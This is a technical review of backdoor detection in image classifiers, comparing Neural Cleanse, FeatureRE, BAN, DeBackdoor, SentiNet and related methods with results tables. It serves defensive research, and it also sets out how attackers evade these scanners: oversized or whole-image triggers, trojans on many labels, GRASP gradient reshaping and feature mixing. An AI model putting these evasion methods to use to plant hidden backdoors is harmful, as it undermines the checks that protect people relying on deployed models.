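Scanning time is not much of an obstacle for classifiers with few labels. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) timed Neural Cleanse at 44 seconds for ten digits and a little over nine minutes for 43 traffic signs. Object detectors, which locate several things in one picture, take far longer to scan because the search must also consider where to place the trigger. In one round of the US programme's competition, scanners had ten minutes per model, but according to the *TrojAI Final Report*, existing tools such as Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours on average. Even so, the report calls trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the competition. One team's method, K-Arm, shortened scans of image classifiers by 62 to 99%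 compared with earlier tools by concentrating on the labels for which the search was progressing fastest.

### What happens as the trigger grows

Wang and colleagues, who developed Neural Cleanse, expected large triggers to be harder to detect and tested this. They trained GTSRB networks with white square triggers ranging from 4 × 4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16 × 16 (25%), keeping everything else the same. Larger triggers produced larger reconstructed patterns. Beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the target label's norm was no longer distinguishable from those of the clean labels, and the anomaly index dropped below 2. This was the first evidence that large triggers can evade Neural Cleanse, as Gao and colleagues correctly claim.

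Neural Cleanse detected triggers covering up to 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. The limit varies because the method flags a label whose norm is more than two scaled deviations below the median, and the clean labels largely determine both the median and the deviation. If the classes look very different, it takes a large change to make the model assign every image to a given class. The clean labels then have high norms, and even a fairly large trigger has a low enough norm to be flagged. Even a moderate trigger can go undetected if small changes are enough, because the clean norms are also low.

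Wang and colleagues add that having more labels raises the clean norms and therefore the limit. YouTube Face, with 1,283 labels, fits this pattern. But GTSRB's limit is only about one percentage point higher than MNIST's, though it has more than four times as many labels. The kind of image and the network probably matter too, so the number of labels alone is not a reliable guide to a new model's limit.

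Huang and colleagues repeated the size test on GTSRB with two trigger patterns in two positions. The table gives the Neural Cleanse anomaly indices and the share of the 32 × 32 image that the trigger covers. A clean network scored 1.42.

| Trigger size | Share of image | First pattern, bottom right | First pattern, upper left | Second pattern, bottom right | Second pattern, upper left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
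| 6 × 6 | 3.5% | 2.82 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.43, with one wrong label as well |
| 8 × 8 | 6.3% | 2.97 | 2.86 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.8% | 2.73 | 2.88 | 2.35 | 2.11 |
| 12 × 12 | 14.1% | 2.44, with one wrong label as well | 2.32, wrong label only | 2.14, two wrong labels only | 1.77 |
| 14 × 14 | 19.1% | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.42 |

The method missed every 14 × 14 trigger. At 12 × 12, three of the four networks still had an index above 2, but only one of those three scans flagged the true target. A defender would have rejected the other two models for the wrong reason, or repaired the wrong label and deployed the trojan. If detection means finding the target, the reliable limit in this test was 10 × 10, about 10% of the image. Wang and colleagues also found that detection fails as the trigger grows, but the limit they reported for the same dataset was roughly twice as large. Huang and colleagues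 were promoting a rival method, which detected all twenty trojans, so they had no reason to tune Neural Cleanse for the best result. They also trained their networks with different settings, poisoning 1% of the data rather than 10%.

### Why the stamped size is not the exact limit

The anomaly index depends on the norm of the reconstructed pattern, which can be far smaller than the norm of the trigger the attacker stamped. The clearest example is the Trojan Square model, whose trigger had a norm of 3,481. The search found a pattern with a norm of 311 that worked about as well, though it appeared in a different part of the image and looked nothing like the original.

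Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the attackers planted the trojan. The attack linked the trigger to particular neurons but also affected others, so many different patterns could set off the trojan, and the search found the smallest. In the models trained on poisoned data, the reconstructed trigger was closer to the original, though the PubFig pattern had only 30% of the original's norm. A network may not learn the whole trigger, and the penalty on the mask removes any pixels the network does not need.

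The GTSRB example also supports this. A label stands out in that model only if its norm is below about 38, but a 14 × 14 white square has a norm of 196. If the clean labels in the size experiment had similar norms, the search must have found a working pattern less than a fifth as large as the square. This is only a rough check because the networks were different, but it suggests that the limits of 18%, 19% and 39% apply to particular triggers and training runs, since detection depends on the smallest pattern that sets off the trojan.

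An attacker can exploit this by training the network to respond only to the complete trigger, so that a search misses the trojan unless it recovers the trigger's precise form. The *TrojAI Final Report* describes such training for patch triggers in object detectors. It also describes GRASP, an attack that reshapes how the network's output changes around triggered images, so that a search guided by gradients no longer finds the trigger. Neither technique requires a larger trigger.

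The evidence on whether Neural Cleanse detects whole-image triggers is thin and conflicting. *Pick your Poison* notes that a trigger resembling a natural reflection barely changes how an image looks but has a large L1 norm, so the trojan can escape detection even when the search reconstructs the trigger. Huang and colleagues added a translucent pattern to entire traffic-sign images, and Neural Cleanse gave an index of 1.44, almost the same as for the clean network. They give the pattern's transparency as 10%, but probably mean that it was 10% as strong as an opaque one, since the original image remains easy to see. If so, its norm would be about 102, close to that of a 10 × 10 square, which the method did detect. The stamped trigger's norm alone would therefore not explain why Neural Cleanse missed the pattern.

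Tests in *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, suggest the opposite. For a blended trigger, probably of the whole-image kind, the search found a pattern with a norm of 575, about 19,600 below the norms of the other classes. Neural Cleanse's schedule for λ aims for a 99% success rate on every label, and the method then compares norms, which differed greatly here. So it should find patterns with success rates around 99% for every class, trojaned or not, although *CLIP-Inspector* criticises it for finding patterns above 99% for all of them. The more worrying result is that the corresponding class in a clean model also had a norm about 7,500 below the others. Whether that gap would cross the threshold depends on how widely the other norms were spread.

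A whole-image trigger can evade Neural Cleanse but does not always do so. Later methods try to remove the size limit by changing what the search counts as a small trigger.

### Several target labels in one model

An attacker can also evade the outlier test by trojaning many labels. The test assumes that most labels are clean. Each trojaned label adds another small norm, which pulls the median down and widens the spread, until no single label looks unusual.

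Wang and colleagues planted separate triggers for a growing number of labels. On GTSRB, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels had one. The method could handle triggers for up to 3 of 10 labels on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face, or roughly 30 to 37% of the labels in each dataset.

The Neural Cleanse paper argues that attackers are unlikely to plant many trojans in one model because they want to avoid discovery. But planting more trojans makes them harder for Neural Cleanse to detect. The MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig networks could learn a trigger for every label with no loss of accuracy on clean images. The exception was YouTube Face, where the average attack success rate fell noticeably once more than 15.6% of labels had triggers, well below the 29% at which detection failed.

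The search still worked when the outlier test failed. In the GTSRB networks with many trojans, the pattern reconstructed for every trojaned label had a smaller norm than the pattern for any clean label, and it resembled the real trigger. A defender could inspect the patterns by eye, or skip the test and repair every label. Repairing every label cut the average attack success rate to 2.83% when all 43 labels had triggers.

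Several triggers for the same label cause a milder problem. Wang and colleagues planted nine 4 × 4 squares in different positions, all with the same target. One search found only one of them, because it looks for a single smallest pattern. After three rounds of searching and repairing, each of the nine triggers succeeded less than 5% of the time.

### Turning the reconstructed trigger into a filter

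A defender who finds a trojan but has no other model to use can build a run-time filter from the reconstructed trigger. The defender stamps the trigger on clean images and selects the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most strongly compared with the same images unstamped. The filter averages these neurons' activations on each new image and rejects the image if the average exceeds a threshold set on clean images.

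The filter can work even when the reconstructed trigger is not an exact copy, as long as it activates the same neurons as the original. On GTSRB, the average activation of these neurons was 43 for clean images, 270 with the reconstructed trigger and 304 with the original. With the threshold set to a false rejection rate of 5%, the filter's false acceptance rate was below 1.63% on all four models trained on poisoned data.

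The FAR was 4.3% and 28.5% on the two models with neuron-targeted triggers. These were the models whose reconstructed triggers looked nothing like the originals, and the reconstructions also relied on mostly different neurons. Wang and colleagues listed the top 1% of neurons for the original and reconstructed triggers in each model. Neurons on both lists made up only 10 to 12% of all the neurons on either list in these two models, compared with 58 to 89% in the other four. A reconstruction can therefore be good enough to detect a trojan but still be a mediocre filter.

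An FRR of 5% is also high for continuous use. The camera system described earlier, with 100,000 clean images a day, would raise 5,000 false alarms daily. Wang and colleagues intend the filter mainly as a temporary measure while the defender repairs the model.

Neural Cleanse recommends repairing the network by retraining it to ignore the trigger. The defender takes a tenth of the original training images, stamps the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those, keeps the correct labels, and trains for one pass. (PubFig had so few images that the researchers used all of them.) The attack success rate fell to 6.7% or less on all six models, and accuracy on clean images dropped by at most 3.6 percentage points. Unlike detection, this step as tested requires clean training data.

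Large triggers make the repair less effective too. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) tested the repair on a traffic-sign network with a Post-it note as the trigger and a face recogniser with sunglasses as the trigger. With the Post-it, the repair lowered the attack success rate from 99.8% to 12.4%. With the sunglasses, the reconstructed patterns had the wrong size, shape and colour, and the attack still succeeded 38.1% of the time after the repair, even though Veldanda and Garg had supplied the target label. They also tested a whole-image trigger, a photo filter that recolours the entire traffic sign. They did not need to supply the label for this trigger, and the repair lowered the success rate from 90.1% to 29.0%.

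## Later reconstruction methods and the size limit

Neural Cleanse misses large triggers because it tests labels by the size of a pixel mask. Later methods change what the search minimises or how the defender judges the result. If they catch large triggers, the size limit comes from the pixel mask and does not apply to reconstruction in general.

### Better searches over pixels

TABOR, a 2019 successor to Neural Cleanse, keeps the mask and adds penalties to the search. According to *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), these penalties discourage large patterns that miss the real trigger and patterns that cover it but include needless noise. They do little to help detect triggers that alter the whole image. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) tested TABOR on WaNet, an attack whose trigger slightly warps the whole image. On CIFAR-10, TABOR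 flagged 3 of 20 trojaned networks and 3 of 20 clean ones, no better than guessing.

Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, removed the mask that Neural Cleanse uses. Neural Cleanse multiplies the mask by the pattern and has to adjust both at once, so the search often gets stuck at a poor solution. It also leaves many mask values between 0 and 0.1, which cannot all be deleted without weakening the trigger. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse needed 725 of the 1,024 pixels to make the network classify 66% of planes as dogs. The new search needed 39 pixels and succeeded 83% of the time.

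The new search gives each pixel two numbers, one for brightening and one for darkening, and minimises

classification loss + α × (total brightening + total darkening)

where α sets the weight of the penalty. Each number passes through a curve that is flat at both ends, so a change tends to settle near zero or near its maximum. Most pixels end up untouched.

Tao and colleagues ran both searches on the four networks that WaNet's creators had published. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices of 1.03 to 1.74, all below the threshold of 2, while the new search gave 2.25 to 3.15. The networks had learned low-level features such as curly lines, so a small pattern could set off a trojan whose real trigger moves every pixel. A search for small patterns can therefore detect a whole-image trigger, although four networks are a small sample and 2.25 is only just over the threshold.

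The method uses less computation than Neural Cleanse and runs about twice as fast on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but it still needs gradients and clean samples. It also finds smaller triggers in clean models. On an untampered ImageNet network, changing 822 of about 50,000 pixels made the network classify 70% of loggerhead turtle images as kangaroos. Trigger norms shrink for labels the attacker did not target as well as for the target label, and the defender still depends on the gap between them.

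### Searching among features

FeatureRE, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, moves the search inside the network. It splits the network at the last convolutional layer, the final layer that scans for local patterns. The first part turns an image into a list of activations, called features, and the second turns them into a label. The researchers noticed that triggered images produce nearly the same values on a small group of features, whatever else the image shows.

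The search looks for that group and for an image transformation that produces those values. It minimises the classification loss when the second part of the network receives

(1 − m) × a + m × t

Here *a* is the features of a clean image, *m* is a mask over the features, and *t* is the average features of the transformed images. This is Neural Cleanse's stamping formula applied to features instead of pixels. A separate neural network transforms the images, so the changes can include warping and recolouring as well as stamping something on the picture.

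FeatureRE still has a size limit, but it applies to features, and by default the mask may cover at most 5% of them. The chosen features must also vary little from one transformed image to the next, and the transformed images must stay close to the originals. This last condition suits faint triggers better than large opaque ones. The main experiments vary the kind of trigger rather than the size of a patch. FeatureRE flags a label if the reconstruction succeeds more than 80% of the time. Since it judges each label separately, an attacker should not be able to hide one trojan by planting many, as they can with Neural Cleanse.

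On CIFAR-10, FeatureRE caught 18 of 20 WaNet networks and 18 of 20 whose trigger was a photo filter, and wrongly flagged one clean network in 20. K-Arm, which speeds up the pixel search, caught nine of the WaNet networks and none of the photo-filter ones. FeatureRE needs access to the network's internals and about ten clean images per class, and its accuracy falls noticeably with fewer images. An attacker who knows the method can train the trojan's features to mix with ordinary ones. This lowered detection accuracy to 65%, where 50% is chance, but it cut the network's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%.

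### Disturbing the neurons

BAN, from Xu and colleagues, alters the network's weights instead of reconstructing an image trigger. The defender multiplies the weights by factors chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. For CIFAR-10, each weight can change by up to 30%, so a weight of 0.50 can move to between 0.35 and 0.65. The errors scatter over many labels in a clean network but tend to fall on the target label in a trojaned one, because the weight changes also activate the neurons that form the trojan's shortcut.

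The result varies from run to run, so BAN adds a second step. It learns a mask that identifies the features needed for correct predictions, then passes only the remaining features through the disturbed network. If the predictions concentrate on one label, BAN reports a trojan.

Xu and colleagues compared BAN with five reconstruction methods on CIFAR-10. Besides those already described, they tested Unicorn, which searches for triggers in several spaces, including pixels and features, and BTI-DBF, which trains a generator to alter only the features that correct predictions don't need. They used their own corrected version of BTI-DBF. The table sums their results over three network designs, so every figure is out of 60 networks.

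| Networks | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | FeatureRE | Unicorn | BTI-DBF, corrected | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 × 3 patch | 56 | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Faint noise blended over the image | 59 | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 34 | 27 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Fewer colours (Bpp) | 9 | 11 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Pattern that differs for each image | 0 | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |

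Neural Cleanse and TABOR did best on the blended noise, even though it covers the whole image. At a strength of 0.2, the noise has a norm of about 0.2 × 1,024, or 205. That is slightly more than the 196 of the 14 × 14 white square at Neural Cleanse's limit on traffic signs. This result is much stronger evidence than the single translucent pattern that Huang and colleagues found Neural Cleanse missed.

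Trigger size does not explain why the older methods fail on the last three rows. The stamping formula can describe blended noise exactly, because the noise is a fixed pattern. But a warp or a reduction in colours changes each pixel by an amount that depends on the picture, so no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce it. For these triggers, the search succeeds only if the network has also learned some simpler cue, like the curly lines that Tao and colleagues found.

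FeatureRE and Unicorn had wider reach but also raised false alarms, though the comparison may be unfair. Xu and colleagues had to retune both, because FeatureRE's default settings missed even small patches and Unicorn's flagged every network, including clean ones. FeatureRE is also slow. It took about five minutes for an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, against 56 seconds for BAN, and would need over 400 hours for a network with 200 ImageNet classes. BAN finished that task in 19 minutes because it doesn't search label by label. However, BAN requires the defender to be able to change the model's weights and to have clean images equal to 1% of the training set, or 500 for CIFAR-10.

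### Why published limits for Neural Cleanse disagree

Rah and Cho (2025), in *Reliable backdoor attack detection for various size of backdoor triggers*, put Neural Cleanse's limit at 8 × 8 pixels, whereas its creators detected triggers up to 14 × 14 on traffic signs. In Rah and Cho's tests on handwritten digits with a white square in the corner, Neural Cleanse detected 94% of cases at 4 × 4 and none at 8 × 8 or 16 × 16. They tested no size between 4 × 4 and 8 × 8, so the limit in their setting lies between 2% and 8% of the 28 × 28 image.

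The choice of dataset explains little of this, because the original researchers also tested digits and detected triggers covering up to 18% of the image, or roughly 12 × 12 pixels. The network is not an obvious cause either, since Rah and Cho chose theirs to match earlier work. Their anomaly index, as printed, omits the scaling factor of 1.4826, but this omission would raise every index and make detection easier.

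A more likely cause is the choice of source class. Rah and Cho poisoned only nines, relabelling them as zeros, and measured how large a pattern was needed to move nines into each of the other classes. A nine needs only a small change to be classified as a four or a seven. Neural Cleanse normally has to move images of every class at once, which takes larger patterns. The innocent labels' norms were therefore probably lower here, which would have lowered the size limit too. Rah and Cho also poisoned 3% of the data, compared with 10% in the original traffic-sign experiment, which could have weakened the trojan. Nobody seems to have changed these settings one at a time.

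Another test suggests that the clean images matter too. In *DeepInspect*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran Neural Cleanse on traffic-sign networks using images recovered from the model instead of real ones. Neural Cleanse missed triggers of 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 pixels, but it also missed one of 2 × 2, which is far too small for the size limit to be the reason.

Rah and Cho's method reverses the search by starting from an image that the defender suspects of carrying a trigger. It measures the smallest change that would make the model assign the image each of the other labels. A triggered nine classified as a zero still looks mostly like a nine, so returning it to its true label should take an unusually small change. The method detected 98% of cases with 8 × 8 triggers and 94% with 16 × 16 triggers, which cover a third of the image.

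This reply avoids the size limit but gives up the main advantage of an offline check, because someone who has just downloaded a model has no triggered images to start from. An ordinary mistake might also look suspicious. If a network misreads a badly written nine as a four, a small change will probably restore the right label too. Rah and Cho give no false alarm rate for clean models.

### Reconstruction with less access

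Chen, Fu and colleagues designed DeepInspect for defenders who have neither clean data nor access to the model's internals. Defenders need only know the input dimensions and the number of labels, and be able to read the model's probabilities. The defender first recovers substitute training images by adjusting inputs until the model confidently assigns them to each label. The defender then trains a generator, a network that produces a trigger for any requested label, with a penalty on triggers whose norm exceeds a set value. Finally, the defender runs an outlier test like Neural Cleanse's.

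Recovering the images and training the generator both use gradient descent against the model under inspection, which ordinarily requires access to the model's gradients. A defender who can see only the model's outputs would have to estimate the gradients from a large number of queries.

On traffic signs, DeepInspect detected every trigger size shown, up to 16 × 16 pixels, or 25% of the image. Its creators still list large triggers as future work. With real clean data, DeepInspect performed about as well as Neural Cleanse. It had more trouble with whole-image triggers, catching 11 of 20 WaNet networks and 6 of 20 with photo filters in the tests by Wang, Mei and colleagues. Because it uses one generator for all labels, DeepInspect was 5 to 10 times faster than Neural Cleanse on networks with 1,000 or more labels, though somewhat slower on those with 10 or 43.

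*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) uses no gradients. The defender needs the model's output probabilities, a small set of clean images and a list of trigger types to look for, such as patches, blends and warps. The method searches for a trigger by simulated annealing. It starts from a random trigger of one type, makes a small random change, and keeps the change if the trigger now works better. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck.

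The attack success rate is too coarse to guide such a search, because a slightly better trigger may not yet flip any label. DeBackdoor therefore gives each image partial credit:

credit = 1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

where *d* is the probability of the target label minus the highest probability of any other label. With λ set to 10, an image at d = −0.2 earns 0.12 and one at d = 0.3 earns 0.95, whereas the plain success rate would count them as 0 and 1. The defender averages the credit over the clean images and usually reports a trojan above 95%.

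On a public set of trojaned and clean models, DeBackdoor perfectly separated trojaned models from clean ones on all four datasets when the trigger was blended over the whole image. It also separated them perfectly for WaNet. AEVA and B3D, two earlier query-only methods that focus on patches, mostly did no better than chance on WaNet. However, DeBackdoor had a large advantage because it was given the kind of warp to look for and the grid sizes WaNet's creators had used. It could miss a type of trigger that isn't on the list it searches.

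Popovic and colleagues' method had one weak result, on large opaque patches. On handwritten digits, where patches reached 10 × 10 pixels, the chance that a trojaned model scored higher than a clean one fell from 100% to 90%. A patch of that size can overwrite the digit, and the search found patterns in the centre of the image that fooled clean networks almost every time. Whenever the method identified the wrong target, it chose eight, which is easy to draw over other digits.

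This size limit is inherent to reconstruction. A search that allows patches large enough to depict the target class will find a working "trigger" in any competent network, but a search restricted to smaller patches can miss a real trigger of that size. Blended triggers avoid this problem because they leave the original picture visible.

### Whole-image triggers in the newest tests

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, address the same confusion between a trigger and the real features of a class. They build on MMBD, which searches for any input that makes the network favour one label by the widest margin. A trojan usually makes this margin abnormally wide, but a class with distinctive features can do the same. Their version, MMBD-CSO, uses ten clean images per class to learn those features and penalises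 inputs that resemble them. This shrinks the margin for labels the trojan doesn't target, but preserves the trojan's contribution to the margin for its target label.

The researchers made the test hard by poisoning only as much data as each attack needed to work. For each kind of attack, they ran every detector five times on ten networks and counted a detection only if the detector named the right target.

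| Dataset | Detector | Clean models wrongly flagged | Warping detected | Fewer colours detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | 28% | 26% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MMBD-CSO | 4% | 88% | 36% |
| GTSRB | Neural Cleanse | 38% | 72% | 100% |
| GTSRB | MMBD-CSO | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, 40 classes | Neural Cleanse | 90% | 38% | 30% |
| TinyImageNet, 40 classes | MMBD-CSO | 12% | 100% | 100% |

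MMBD-CSO detects most of these whole-image triggers well, but with a false alarm rate of 4 to 14%, a defender would still reject some good models. It is weaker against triggers that differ for each image, detecting 28 to 84% of them. When the warp worked on only one source class of CIFAR-10, MMBD-CSO detected 20% and Neural Cleanse detected none. Neural Cleanse's false alarm rate is far higher here than in Xu and colleagues' tests, possibly because it had 100 clean CIFAR-10 images instead of 500.

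Yang and colleagues also added their penalty to Neural Cleanse but kept the pixel mask. Detection of the warp did not improve on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 26% to 54%, with almost no change in false alarms, so the mask is only part of the reason Neural Cleanse misses the warp.

According to the *TrojAI Final Report*, reconstruction still assumes that the trigger is consistent and small in feature space. An attacker can try to violate that assumption too. In *Checkerboard* (2026), neither BTI-DBF nor the original MMBD detected a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The paper suggests that the pattern overlaps too thoroughly with the image's own content for BTI-DBF to separate them. A flaw in BTI-DBF may have contributed. Xu and colleagues found that the original version missed all 20 of their networks with blended noise, but caught all 20 once they added a penalty on the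 size of its feature mask.

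## SentiNet: testing suspicious image regions at run time

SentiNet works on the image the model has just received, unlike trigger reconstruction. It tests whether the part of the image that most influenced the prediction produces the same label when placed on other images.

Chou and colleagues designed SentiNet for anything an attacker can place in front of a camera, including trojan triggers and adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that mislead a network nobody has tampered with. Their tests used the patch from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). When Brown's team put that patch on a table as a sticker, a network classified the photograph as a toaster with 99% confidence.

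### From an image to a suspicious region

One example in the SentiNet paper is a photograph of the actress Mary Astor with a trojan trigger stamped on it. A trojaned face recogniser labels the photograph "A.J. Buckley", the attacker's target. To test the trigger, SentiNet must first separate it from the face.

SentiNet first looks for other labels that might fit the image. The selective search algorithm divides the image into segments by colour, shape, texture and size. The defender runs the network on each segment and keeps the labels it assigns most confidently, excluding the original prediction. Chou and colleagues keep two labels for ImageNet photographs, which show about 1.5 classes of object on average. A segment with Astor's face but no trigger would probably get another person's label.

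The next step uses Grad-CAM, a method for explaining the decisions of image classifiers. As Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe it, the method works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Each map is a grid of activations showing where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of a label's score with respect to every activation in a map, and the average of these gradients becomes the map's weight. The heat at each position is then

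heat = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

where w₁ is the weight of the first map and a₁ is its activation at that position. Suppose one map responds to the trigger and has a weight of 0.4, while another responds to skin and has a weight of −0.2. Where their activations are 5 and 1, the heat is 0.4 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Where they are 0 and 4, the sum is −0.8, so the heat is zero.

SentiNet keeps every heatmap position whose value is at least 15% of the maximum, the same threshold that Selvaraju and colleagues used to draw boxes around objects. The resulting region is coarse. In VGG-16, the network design used in most SentiNet tests, the heatmap has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image.

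In the Astor photograph, the region for "A.J. Buckley" includes both the trigger and parts of the face. SentiNet therefore runs Grad-CAM again for each of the other labels. Those regions cover the face but tend to avoid the trigger, because the trigger usually lowers the score of every label except the target. Subtracting them from the original region leaves mostly the trigger. In the workshop version of the paper, Chou and colleagues also keep the original region as a candidate, so two other labels give three regions to test.

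### Images fooled, and confidence under noise

SentiNet pastes each candidate region onto a set of clean images (100 in the experiments), runs the network on them, and counts how many get the same label as the suspect input. A trigger that works on any image should give nearly all of them that label, whereas a small benign detail, such as an ear or a collar, should change few.

This count is not enough to identify an attack, because a large region can change the label whatever it contains. If someone else's face covers most of a clean image, the network will identify the new face. The defender therefore repeats the test with the region's content replaced by a meaningless pattern of the same shape, normally random noise, and records the network's average confidence in its predictions. Confidence stays high when the noise covers little of importance, because the network still recognises the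 clean images. If confidence falls, the region is large enough to hide the objects underneath, which could explain the changed labels.

An attack should therefore score high on both measurements. A region is suspicious if it fools the model on 95 of 100 images and confidence under noise stays at 0.9. If that confidence instead falls to 0.2, the region could just be a large piece of an ordinary photograph.

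The defender has no examples of attacks, so SentiNet fits the dividing line to clean inputs. The defender runs clean images through the whole procedure and plots each as a point, with images fooled on one axis and noise confidence on the other. The program divides the first axis into intervals, takes the point with the highest confidence in each, and fits a curve through these points. It then averages the distances from the curve to the clean points outside it, and flags a new input only if it lies further out than that average. Some clean points will normally exceed the average too, so some false alarms are expected. The workshop version replaces the curve with a standard one-class classifier, which also learns from clean examples alone.

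### Tests on faces, road signs and patches

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three networks that other researchers had published. The face recogniser had a square trigger and came from the same group as the Trojan Square model that Neural Cleanse examined. Gu and colleagues had trained the road-sign detector to classify stop signs with a yellow flower as warning signs. The third network was an ordinary ImageNet classifier attacked with Brown's toaster patch, which covered about 25% of the image. In every test, Chou and colleagues counted only attack images that had fooled the network.

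| Test | Attack images | Clean images | FAR | FRR | FAR without subtraction | FRR without subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned face recogniser | 368 | 400 | 0.82% | 0.25% | 12.23% | 0.75% |
| Poisoned road-sign detector | 130 | 145 | 14.93% | 13.10% | 14.39% | 23.45% |
| One adversarial patch | 338 | 400 | 1.48% | 4.75% | 1.48% | 5.00% |
| Two smaller patches | 369 | 400 | 0.81% | 4.75% | not given | not given |

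On faces, SentiNet missed 3 of the 368 attacks and raised one false alarm. Without subtracting the other labels' regions, it missed 45. Chou and colleagues explain that this trojan seems to work through the trigger and the face together, so Grad-CAM often highlights both. Subtraction made little difference for the toaster patch, which is conspicuous enough for Grad-CAM to isolate.

SentiNet can find a trigger that isn't in one piece. When the researchers put two patches on opposite sides of the image, SentiNet's region covered both 97.4% of the time. They also tested a printed version of the patch, which SentiNet detected with high reliability, according to the workshop paper.

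The road-sign result was much weaker, with errors on about one image in seven. Chou and colleagues give two likely causes. The detector's pooling layer is small, which makes the heatmap coarser, and the photographs have low resolution, with some stop signs only about 30 × 30 pixels. A coarse heatmap can't follow the outline of a flower a few pixels wide, so the extracted region probably includes part of the sign or misses part of the flower. The researchers also had to adapt a network built to locate objects in a wide scene. They bypassed the part that predicts an object's position, placed each cropped sign on a larger blank image, and supplied the sign's position themselves.

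These error rates may understate false alarms on clean images. Chou and colleagues say they drew the boundary from points in their clean dataset, and it isn't clear whether they measured false alarms on different images. All 145 clean images in the road-sign test showed stop signs, so the test didn't measure the false alarm rate for other signs.

Gao and colleagues compare SentiNet with STRIP, quoting a false acceptance rate of 5.74% and a false rejection rate of 6.04% for SentiNet. These are averages over the face, road-sign and single-patch tests. The road-sign test accounts for most of both, and without it they would be 1.15% and 2.5%. The single-patch test involves no trojan, so the evidence on trojans comes from two networks with one trigger each.

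The pasting test depends on the trigger working on most clean images. A source-specific trigger works only on images from the classes the attacker chose, and Gao and colleagues list SentiNet among the methods ineffective against such triggers. If an attacker chose 50 of 170 people as sources and the clean images were spread evenly over all 170, the trigger would work on only about 29 of every 100 images.

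### Why the check takes seconds

On the researchers' machine, one run of the network took 2.5 seconds, whether on a single image or a batch. A full SentiNet check took 23.3 seconds when the steps ran one after another:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Original prediction | 2.5 |
| Selective search | 2.25 |
| Finding the other labels | 2.5 |
| Three runs of Grad-CAM | 1.05 |
| Three regions, each pasted with its own content and with noise | 15 |

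With enough hardware, most of these steps can run at the same time, which cuts the total to 7.6 seconds, about three times as long as the prediction alone. Chou and colleagues think such a delay may be acceptable for face recognition but may be impractical for autonomous driving. Each input also needs about 100 others for the pasting tests, so a system that normally processes images in batches would need about 100 times the memory.

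The threefold figure is doubtful because it assumes that an ordinary prediction takes 2.5 seconds. Elsewhere, the same paper says that SentiNet raises the time from milliseconds to several seconds, a far larger increase. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, ran a complete defence on a VGG-16 face recogniser in 30 milliseconds, including the prediction, so the 2.5-second prediction time probably reflects a slow set-up. Even if each run of the network took milliseconds, SentiNet would still add about 2.5 seconds, almost all of it from selective search, which divides up the image without using the network. Doan and colleagues put the acceptable delay for self-driving cars at around 100 milliseconds.

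### Why Grad-CAM needs internal access

SentiNet requires internal access because it uses Grad-CAM, which needs the network's activations and gradients. Someone who downloads a model has these, but a customer who sends images to a company's server does not. Gao and colleagues nevertheless list SentiNet as a black-box method.

Chou and colleagues chose Grad-CAM because it leaves the network unchanged. An older technique, CAM, requires the defender to replace the network's last layers. When Chou and colleagues replaced those layers in the trojaned face recogniser, the trojan became undetectable.

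A defender with output-only access could instead find influential regions by covering one part of the image at a time and recording how far the label's probability falls. Selvaraju and colleagues found that this produces maps very similar to Grad-CAM's, but that Grad-CAM takes orders of magnitude less computation. The rest of SentiNet needs only the predicted labels, their probabilities and the clean images, so an output-only version is possible in principle. It would have to run the network many more times, though, and SentiNet already runs it many times.

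### Two explanations for the failure on large triggers

SentiNet detected 98.5% of the opaque patches that covered a quarter of the image. To find its limit, Chou and colleagues enlarged the patch and watched the two measurements. Confidence under noise fell as the patch grew. With patches above about 35% of the image, they could make the patch more transparent until the input dropped below the boundary, while the attack still succeeded 90% of the time. (They give the 35% as the ratio of patch to input, presumably by area.)

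They explain that a large region hides the object underneath, so the network's confidence falls even when the region contains only noise. The attack therefore looks like a large piece of an ordinary image. Gao and colleagues agree that SentiNet is less effective against large triggers, but for a different reason. They argue that pasting a large region containing the trigger onto other images causes few misclassifications, so SentiNet accepts the input as clean.

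The algorithm supports Chou and colleagues, because SentiNet pastes the suspicious region onto each clean image at full strength. If the region contains the whole trigger, an input-agnostic trigger should make the model misclassify nearly all of those images. A larger region also covers more of the clean image, so the number of misclassified images should rise with the region's size. Chou and colleagues warn that benign regions also have this effect, and they added the noise test because of it.

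In the extreme case where the region covers the entire image, all 100 pasted images are copies of the suspect input and receive its label. The noise test then uses 100 images of pure noise, on which confidence is low. A clean input whose region covered the entire image would produce the same two numbers, so no boundary could separate it from a trojaned one.

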